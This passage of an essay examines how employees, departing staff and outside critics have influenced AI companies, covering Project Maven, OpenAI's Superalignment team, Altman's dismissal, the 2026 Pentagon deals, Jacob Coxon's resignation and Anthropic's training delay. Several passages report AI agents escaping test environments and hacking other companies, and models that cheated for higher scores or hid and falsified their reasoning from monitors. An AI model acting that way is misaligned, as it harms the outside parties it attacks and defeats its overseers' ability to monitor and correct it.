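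The staff deserve most of the credit for this. They had no formal say over contracts, and Google's leaders gave way only as the protest grew. But giving way cost Google little, since the Maven contract was worth just a few million dollars. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* notes that Palantir took over the work, and puts Palantir's Maven investment at $13 billion today. The protesters kept their own work out of the drone programme but did not stop the programme, so the replaceability argument applies to companies as well as to chemists.

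Their other achievement, Google's ban on weapons work, lasted longer. Google kept it for nearly seven years before removing it in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and gave it four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". That was a remarkable thing for safety researchers to win, because they usually have to compete with product teams for scarce chips.

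The promise was worth less than it sounded because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, spread over four years. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is less than 1% of what it has in 2026.

The team apparently didn't get even that. People familiar with its work told the press in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

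Sutskever and Leike were senior enough to get OpenAI to publicly promise their team chips, but they couldn't make the company keep the promise. OpenAI had set no yearly amounts, and nobody outside could check how many chips the team received. The company got good publicity immediately, but it wouldn't have had to give up most of the chips until later, when product teams wanted them too.

### The board that couldn't fire Sam Altman

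Sutskever had lost most of his influence before Leike resigned, in the one episode where staff clearly decided what happened at an AI company. A charity's board controlled OpenAI and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

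OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but it gave the staff almost no explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, soon offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and even Sutskever signed it. OpenAI rehired Altman within the week (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*), and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* cites the episode as evidence that employees have some power, since their support is why Altman still runs the company.

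The directors never said they had dismissed Altman over a particular danger, and a review that OpenAI commissioned concluded that safety concerns weren't the reason, so the outcome wasn't simply a defeat for safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the directors' reasons, the staff used their power to overcome the board that was there to restrain the company.

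Staff would probably find it harder to use the same threat to make a company safer, because the conditions in 2023 were unusually good. Everyone wanted the same simple thing, Altman's return, and Microsoft's offer meant that nobody would be out of work. Employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were due to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. People who threatened to quit over the danger of AI would be giving up money. They also couldn't threaten to move to Microsoft, because building the same technology there would make no sense as a protest against building it.

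### Letters about military AI

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human authorisation. The government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to hold the same limits. The letter had just over 200 signatures at first (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026) and nearly 900 by March (Fortune, 2026).

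Insiders at OpenAI seemed to be asking for what the company already wanted. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported on 27 February that OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day and said the deal protected both limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

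Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. Other staff objected too, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman then apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The staff can claim some credit, but the boycott alone gave OpenAI a reason to apologise.

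Google's staff achieved less when more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter on Monday 27 April opposing all classified work. They argued that Google couldn't enforce any promise about how its models are used on the military's closed networks, because it can't see what they are doing there. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that the company signed a classified deal at four o'clock that afternoon. Under the deal, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

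Several changes may explain why protest worked in 2018 but failed in 2026. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google learned from that episode and shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. Layoffs and the idea that AI might replace engineers had also weakened employees' position. Google could point out that some rivals had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had suffered for refusing them. One DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know the deal existed.

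Google did withdraw from one military project that year, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for drone swarms. It withdrew in February, more than two months before the letter to Pichai. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but The Next Web cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. A few reviewers with a formal role apparently got Google to turn down military work, which the letter's hundreds of signatories couldn't do, although the reviewers were dealing with an obvious weapon and a much smaller commitment.

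### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried a different approach. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner), he describes trying for months to stop the deal, in particular by winning over Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, whom Google could not risk losing. Dean had joined as roughly the thirtieth employee and helped to lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model. In 2018 he had pledged not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

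Turner persuaded Dean to sign a court brief in support of Anthropic. The brief seems to have had some effect, since a former official told reporters that it had added to the Pentagon's worries that Google would back out of a deal again. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, passed it to senior policy staff, who handed it to junior colleagues and never gave Turner an answer. A few weeks later Google signed the Pentagon deal. Turner found out from a group chat and left the company in June.

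Turner had hoped Dean would threaten to resign. He guesses that Dean didn't, because otherwise the deal would have contained at least one binding restriction. But it's also possible that Dean made the threat and Pichai called his bluff. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Dean left Google in August to found a company with three colleagues. Nobody has publicly connected his departure to the Pentagon.

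The experience convinced Turner that staying inside a company to influence it doesn't work. When colleagues say they are staying to steer Google in a better direction, he replies, "What steering?" He asks when their influence would ever produce a binding provision if it couldn't produce even one in the clearest case they were ever likely to face.

This question applies to Hassabis, who has said he wanted a seat so he could help decide safety issues when they came up. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but thinks Google's terms were near the worst he had imagined possible. The case is less conclusive about safety work in general, because Google was under pressure from a government that had just punished a competitor for refusing, and few decisions about testing or monitoring a model involve an opponent as powerful as the Pentagon.

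### When the leaders sign too

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Far more people signed it than had signed the letters about military AI, and the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

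But the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the work down, and asked nothing of their employers. They said every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore poor evidence of what staff can make their leaders do.

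The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. An engineer who privately wants to slow down learns from the list of signatories that their boss and a rival company's chief scientist do too. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work around the start of September, it mentioned the letter, which its leaders and many employees had signed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the slowdown a good first step but wanted predictable limits that outsiders could verify, not "ad hoc decisions".

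Accidents were changing leaders' minds at the same time. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, which no petition had done, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

### Models that staff don't want to release

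In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Models trained by trial and error get better at cheating when cheating earns a higher score. The most advanced models had also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

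Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had already delayed training one model to improve security.

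Anthropic's answer includes a good objection to what some staff were proposing. A model that is never sold can still help build its successor, and people outside the company will know less about it. An insider who won a policy of internal use only might protect the public from hackers but make a loss of control more likely.

It isn't clear how much the staff had influenced either company by November. Both companies were holding back models that the sources described as far more powerful than their public ones, but a company has its own reasons not to sell a product it can't control, even if its staff don't object. The employees certainly let the public know that these debates were happening.

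### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei gave details of the delay that Anthropic's spokesperson had mentioned. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He also said he would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

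Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, think it matters much less. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is presumably so low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. If engineers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the model they start in January can make up most of the lost time.

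Anthropic will also try a less noticeable measure, which is to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Even the two-week delay is roughly five to seven times as long as the effect of the pretraining delay, because the wait would apply to one model after another. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

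The delay could still matter more than the figure of two or three days suggests. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from developing its most advanced models to alignment and related projects. If they find a serious flaw in the next model before it exists, that will matter more than when training began.

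The safety staff probably influenced the timing and details of the slowdown more than the decision itself. Hubinger had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and the people who work on alignment and security presumably told Amodei that neither was good enough yet. But Hubinger was quoting Amodei, who had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave the sudden acceleration of AI as his first reason. The safety staff were supplying evidence to a chief executive who wanted to act on it. Amodei still rejects the halt that some insiders want.

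### What gave insiders power

The number of protesters matters mainly as a share of the workforce. The protesters of 2026 were a much smaller group in a much bigger company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to nearly 200,000 by 2025.

| Protest | Signatures | Share of workforce | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 | about 5% | Google dropped the contract |
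| OpenAI, dismissal of Altman, 2023 | over 700 | over 90% | OpenAI rehired Altman |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | about 1,000 | about 0.5% | Google kept the deal |

Three cases are too few to show how large a share is enough, and the companies also stood to lose different amounts by giving in. Maven was a small contract. By 2026, refusing the Pentagon could mean losing government business and perhaps being blacklisted. A safety researcher who wants an extra week of testing is asking for a sacrifice closer in size to giving up Maven. Getting a company to stop training new models would take far more support than any protest over safety has had.

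Even a few employees can have leverage if they are hard to replace and the company believes they will really leave. Nobody knows whether Dean's departure could have stopped Google's deal, because there is no public sign that he threatened it in time. A company can also weaken a group of senior staff by offering a few of them large bonuses to stay.

People may have the most bargaining power over an AI company before they join it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is plausible, because someone with three job offers hurts a company simply by turning it down. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and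 it favours his strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits care about.

Formal authority gave insiders less influence than one might expect. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Google's ethics reviewers had less power, but they used it successfully on a project that few people would have resigned to defend. A safety researcher may achieve more with the right to block one release, if colleagues accept that right, than with a seat on a board that staff don't trust.

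Insiders got the quickest results when company leaders agreed with them, but they can also claim the least credit for those results. They are still useful in such cases, because a chief executive who is willing to slow down needs someone to say when. A researcher who asks a sympathetic boss for a delay may achieve more than one who asks a hostile boss to stop for good. But the insiders' influence could disappear as soon as the boss changes his mind.

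### Staying in order to sound the alarm

Some insiders don't expect to change their company's decisions, but stay so they can warn the world if they see that a catastrophe is close. Joe Rogero, who advises engineers never to work at a leading AI company, sympathizes with this plan, but in June 2025 he gave three reasons to doubt that it would work.

Rogero doubted, first, that a new recruit would see the most important information. Companies worry about leaks, so they will keep that information for senior researchers, and will probably restrict it further as the danger grows. Some people who are already senior say in private that they would speak out, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do.

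The second was that an insider usually gets only one chance. Even if the law stops a company from firing a whistleblower, managers can move that person away from sensitive work. An insider who knows this will want to save the warning for the right moment, and may wait until it's too late.

Rogero also doubted that people would recognise the right moment. He thought there was already plenty of evidence that the companies were being reckless, and that there would probably be no single tipping point. A politician may see what a researcher considers proof as one more technical dispute, so the researcher has to keep waiting for something more obvious.

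Events since then partly answer the doubt about access. More than two dozen people told Axios about the debates over unreleased models, so knowledge of the problem had spread well beyond a few executives. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also argues that people inside a company understand how it builds its systems much better than outsiders do, and can better predict what will happen next. But Turner, who worked at Google DeepMind and had spent months on the Pentagon deal, still learned of it from a group chat. Outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, such as METR's at Anthropic, may eventually be better placed to raise an alarm than a junior researcher, provided the company doesn't remove their most worrying findings.

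The second doubt applies mainly to someone who goes public alone with secret documents. The people who spoke to Axios stayed anonymous and can speak again. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave their names and kept their jobs. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, warned of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, and compared it to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". But these warnings are less risky for insiders partly because they are weaker. Outsiders can't check an anonymous account of a dangerous model, and Gao was describing a general danger that OpenAI's chief scientist had also acknowledged.

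Rogero's doubt about clarity is the hardest to answer, and the Axios report somewhat supports it. Researchers at two companies said that their best models might be impossible to control. That seems like the kind of news an insider would stay to deliver, but both companies kept training models. Part of the problem is that "difficult to control" is a matter of degree.

Insiders can report a broken promise much more clearly when the promise is specific. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay, one commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have paused anyway. Another replied that if the company were secretly racing ahead, somebody would blow the whistle. That is believable, because an engineer would know whether the training run had started, and a journalist would understand the answer. If Anthropic did pause but had planned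 to all along, that would be much harder to expose, because only a few people would know the original schedule.

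## What have people who left, and outside critics, changed?

People who dislike what their organisation is doing can complain or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and argued that exit can weaken voice because the members who care most about quality, whose criticism the organisation most needs, are often the first to go. His example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained most sent their goods by road instead. But managers also pay more attention to complaints from someone who might leave. Employees lose that leverage once they have resigned, and have little of it if they clearly never will.

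Hirschman also saw that some exits are incomplete. A bad brand of soap no longer affects you once you stop buying it, but if you take your child out of a bad state school, you still live in a town full of its former pupils. Someone who resigns from an AI company is more like the parent, since the replacement of humans would affect leavers and insiders alike. Hirschman thought the real choice in such cases was between voice from inside and voice from outside. He also warned that when an organisation does more harm as it gets worse, its members grow surer that they must stay to prevent a disaster, so they find it harder to leave just as the reasons for leaving grow.

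### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. He had done similar research at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to act responsibly.

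*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone, and suggested that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He said he was leaving the industry.

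The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the first one had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the software blogger paddo compares this with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and 1 million for that of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read it carefully must be much smaller. But this applies to all three figures, and Coxon's was still about 28 times Leike's.

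Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he left, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, he told Axios (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Giving up those shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still had a financial stake in the industry because he kept his OpenAI shares, though the ban he suggested would presumably have lowered their value.

In the same interview Coxon conceded that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it might, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also said that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive inside Anthropic, and could help people justify pushing ahead. This may be the most useful thing he reported, because the argument that someone worse would develop the technology first depends on how reckless the rivals are,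 and outsiders have little idea how carefully anyone at Anthropic has checked.

Coxon's concession is slightly at odds with his charge that neither company is acting responsibly, unless racing is itself irresponsible, which seems to be what he meant. But he was describing what people at the companies believe, not a particular rule they had broken, so he gave regulators very little to investigate.

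### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Two of Coxon's colleagues backed him within hours. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan to align superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Nolan adds that Marks blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals for the companies' decision to keep building, and that he said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

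The three men agreed on most of the facts, so the facts alone don't explain why only Coxon left. Stanciuc sees a trap in which everyone believes the risk is real and nobody believes they can stop alone. Hubinger accepted this reasoning as grounds to keep working, but Coxon did not.

Their jobs probably matter too. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost some capability research and a critic who had barely had time to gain influence. If Hubinger left, it would lose the person who leads the search for the missing plan. This is only a good reason for him to stay if the search has a decent chance of succeeding in time, and his own statement isn't encouraging about that.

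Because he had stayed, Hubinger could also give better evidence than Coxon. A pretraining researcher who says there is no alignment plan might not have heard of it, but the head of alignment science would know. paddo thinks the posts spread so far because colleagues confirmed them. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, thinks the message was old and people had finally become scared enough to believe it. Garfinkle's explanation fits the events of that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems. The colleagues' replies came the same night as the posts, so it's hard to tell the two explanations apart.

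In 1989 thousands of East Germans fled through Hungary, and many who stayed began to demonstrate, some chanting "We're staying here". Hirschman had argued that people leaving usually weakens protest, but he revised that view in a 1993 essay because the departures had shown everyone else how many people were unhappy. Similarly, after Coxon left, another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called his account broadly accurate, and two members of OpenAI's safety staff said they also thought the companies should slow down.

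Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that more than 1,100 AI insiders had signed the letter about pacing AI by late July, before Coxon resigned. The resignation brought their worries to a much larger audience and led Hubinger to put a number on them.

Even people who thought Coxon was wrong about the danger found this useful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised exaggerated claims about AI for years, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he liked the posts for revealing what people at the two companies think. He also defended Coxon against false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, and complained that journalists rarely separated what Coxon could know from what he was guessing.

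### What did the resignation cause?

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) covered it the same day. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo, and said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "we need to slow down". The order of events supports giving Coxon some of the credit for this, but not all of it.

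| Date in 2026 | Event | Connection with Coxon's exit |
|---|---|---|
| June | Amodei calls for government intervention in AI | Came before it |
| July | Staff and leaders sign *Pacing the Frontier* | Came before it |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist favours slowing down | Came before it |
| 8–9 September | Hubinger and Marks reply | Shown, since they were answering Coxon |
| 9 September | Senator Bernie Sanders promises a bill to pause AI | Sanders agreed with Coxon, but was already drafting it |
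| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Sequence only |
| 13 September | Amodei says he mostly agrees with Coxon | Shown, since he names Coxon |
| October | METR staff get access to Anthropic | Follows from the essay |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay | Sequence only |

In the essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, and Coxon is not one of them. The first is the sudden acceleration of AI, which increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

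Leaders don't always give their real reasons, and Anthropic had a strong motive to answer Coxon well because it was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or how urgent it sounded, but he can't have given Amodei the idea that AI needed outside restraint. Leath (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* that Amodei was already asking for government intervention in June.

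Amodei's essay gives clearer evidence that he listened to insiders and outside experts than that he listened to anyone who quit. He took its central phrase from *Pacing the Frontier*, which one of his co-founders and many of his employees had signed. When he described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", he linked to an investigation that METR, the outside evaluator, had published on 26 August.

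Amodei's plan has three steps. First, leading companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

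Unlike Coxon, though, he doesn't want to stop training models. paddo complains that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is too harsh on the plan as a whole, since METR's staff did get their access in October, even if nobody can trace that access to Coxon. But paddo is right that Anthropic still decides how fast it goes, which Coxon thought a private company shouldn't do.

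The political reaction is also hard to measure. Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but paddo notes that Sanders was already working on one. Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican senator, called the posts "scary as hell". It probably matters that politicians so far apart were alarmed by the same thing, but that is still far from passing a law. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, and there is no sign that his posts interrupted the training.

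### The exit that created Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues quit OpenAI without much public fuss and founded Anthropic in 2021, making them the most consequential group to leave an AI company so far. In a Bloomberg interview quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he left OpenAI*, he asked why anyone would argue with people they don't trust "when you don't have the same vision". In Hirschman's terms, the founders gave up on voice and chose exit, though they had to create the competitor they left for.

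Amodei defends this choice in his November essay. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI, though some people talk as if it were fixed, like the odds in a roll of the dice. This view underlies his "race to the top", and there is some evidence that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, drawing on ideas from METR, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months.

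The founders also gave OpenAI a strong rival. Anthropic says it held back an early version of Claude in 2022 to avoid starting a race, but it released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started one. By 2026 each company could cite the other as a reason to hurry. Coxon was by then leaving Anthropic because of much the same reasoning that had led Amodei to found it.

The departures to Anthropic probably also made dissent inside OpenAI weaker. When the board fired Altman in 2023, almost none of the staff sided with the board. Some of the people most likely to have supported it had left for Anthropic nearly three years earlier.

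Nobody can say with confidence whether the world would be safer if the founders had stayed, or had left and campaigned instead. But people who leave to start a more careful company will probably face the same pressures there, and they will have a financial stake in believing that the company handles them well.

### Leike, Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Jan Leike also went from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he first explained publicly why he had left, writing on 17 May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days later, OpenAI set up a board safety committee and Leike announced his new job. Altman initially sat on the committee but left in September, which made it more independent.

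OpenAI was surely responding to criticism, but Leike was only one of the critics. Ilya Sutskever had resigned the same week, and journalists were asking about the agreements OpenAI made departing staff sign. The committee also didn't bring back Leike's team or the computing power OpenAI had promised the team. Leike continued his research at Anthropic, so his exit moved some safety work from one company to another. Whether that made anyone safer depends on how likely each company was to need that work and to use it.

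Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. His refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement helped end OpenAI's use of them. A year later he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI systems take over the research at a fictional company. In one ending, the company races on and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small committee ends up in control of an extremely powerful AI. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the forecast.

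It isn't obvious how much Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI contributed to the forecast. Before he joined the company, he had already made his name with a 2021 essay about what AI would be like in 2026. *AI 2027* relies mostly on public trends and on guesses about how they will continue. Having worked at OpenAI probably helped Kokotajlo more by attracting readers than by giving him information. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, where he now works, also didn't need secret information to work out how little Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities.

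But in *AI 2027*, the public discovers that the company's AI may be out of control only because an insider leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and the leak leads the government to intervene. So even someone who had brought about change by leaving thought outsiders would need a source inside when the danger became acute.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop suppressing criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked for protection for people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. California later passed a law giving whistleblowers some protection.

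### How likely is a resignation to bring reform?

In the invented example of the safety researcher, leaving publicly was better than staying if it had more than an 8% chance of producing a reform such as compulsory independent tests. The record can't show whether 8% is realistic, but it rules out some higher estimates.

Suppose a dozen people have left as publicly as Leike did, and none has clearly brought about a reform on that scale. If each had an independent 8% chance of doing so, the probability that all twelve would fail is 0.92 to the power of 12, or about 37%. If each had a 30% chance, that probability is only about 1%. So the chance could be 8%, but it is almost certainly not 30%.

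The calculation is crude because resignations aren't independent. Reporters knew what to ask Coxon partly because others had resigned before him. If Congress requires independent tests in 2027, Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon might each deserve some of the credit, even if none of them caused it alone. Resignations that got attention are also easier to know about, so a researcher who expects to get less attention than Leike did should start with a figure well below the one that seems right for him.

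The 8% threshold also came from a case where the researcher's safety work was valuable. For someone like Coxon the threshold is much lower, and could even be zero, because leaving a capability job may do some good even if nobody reads about it.

### Laws that outsiders passed

Coxon and Marks both described companies that keep going partly because they fear what their rivals will do. A resignation can't do much about this because it affects one company at a time, but a law can bind all of them. Most people who have passed such laws never worked at an AI company.

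California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that several campaign groups had sponsored and Anthropic had endorsed. Large developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

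New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, sponsored by the legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after getting amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

People inside the companies and people who had left supplied much of the material for these laws. The published safety plans resemble the scaling policies that companies had already written, and the whistleblower protection resembles what Kokotajlo and his colleagues had asked for. This presumably made SB 53 easier to pass, because companies could hardly call their own practices impossible. It also limited what the law could change. The law made it riskier for a company to abandon its safety plan quietly, but gave nobody in California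 the power to stop a model that the company's own plan allowed.

However, insiders' support wasn't enough when a bill went further than their employers wanted. The employees who backed SB 1047 understood the technology better than almost anyone in Sacramento, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Campaigners and legislators had to come back the next year with one he would sign.

### Evaluators, petitions and elections

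Independent evaluators depend on insiders more directly than legislators do. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and its staff need the companies' models and records for much of their work. Amodei's use of METR's August investigation shows what this arrangement can achieve. A company's own researchers might have described the Hugging Face attack just as well, but OpenAI's would have had an obvious reason to play it down and Anthropic's to play it up. METR can't make a company show it more than the company wants to, though a leak can sometimes provide the missing information.

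In October 2026, outside critics obtained a leaked draft of Anthropic's bill for Congress. Mowshowitz compared it with an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, and found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei publicly replied to Nathan Calvin's complaints about the bill, but Calvin and Mowshowitz could assess it only because the text had leaked.

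In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. More than 100,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. The signatories didn't need to know what was happening inside any company to say that they hadn't agreed to it. Eleven months later, Sanders promised to ban superintelligence. His promise resembles what they wanted, but nobody has shown that he got the idea from them, and the companies went on trying to build it.

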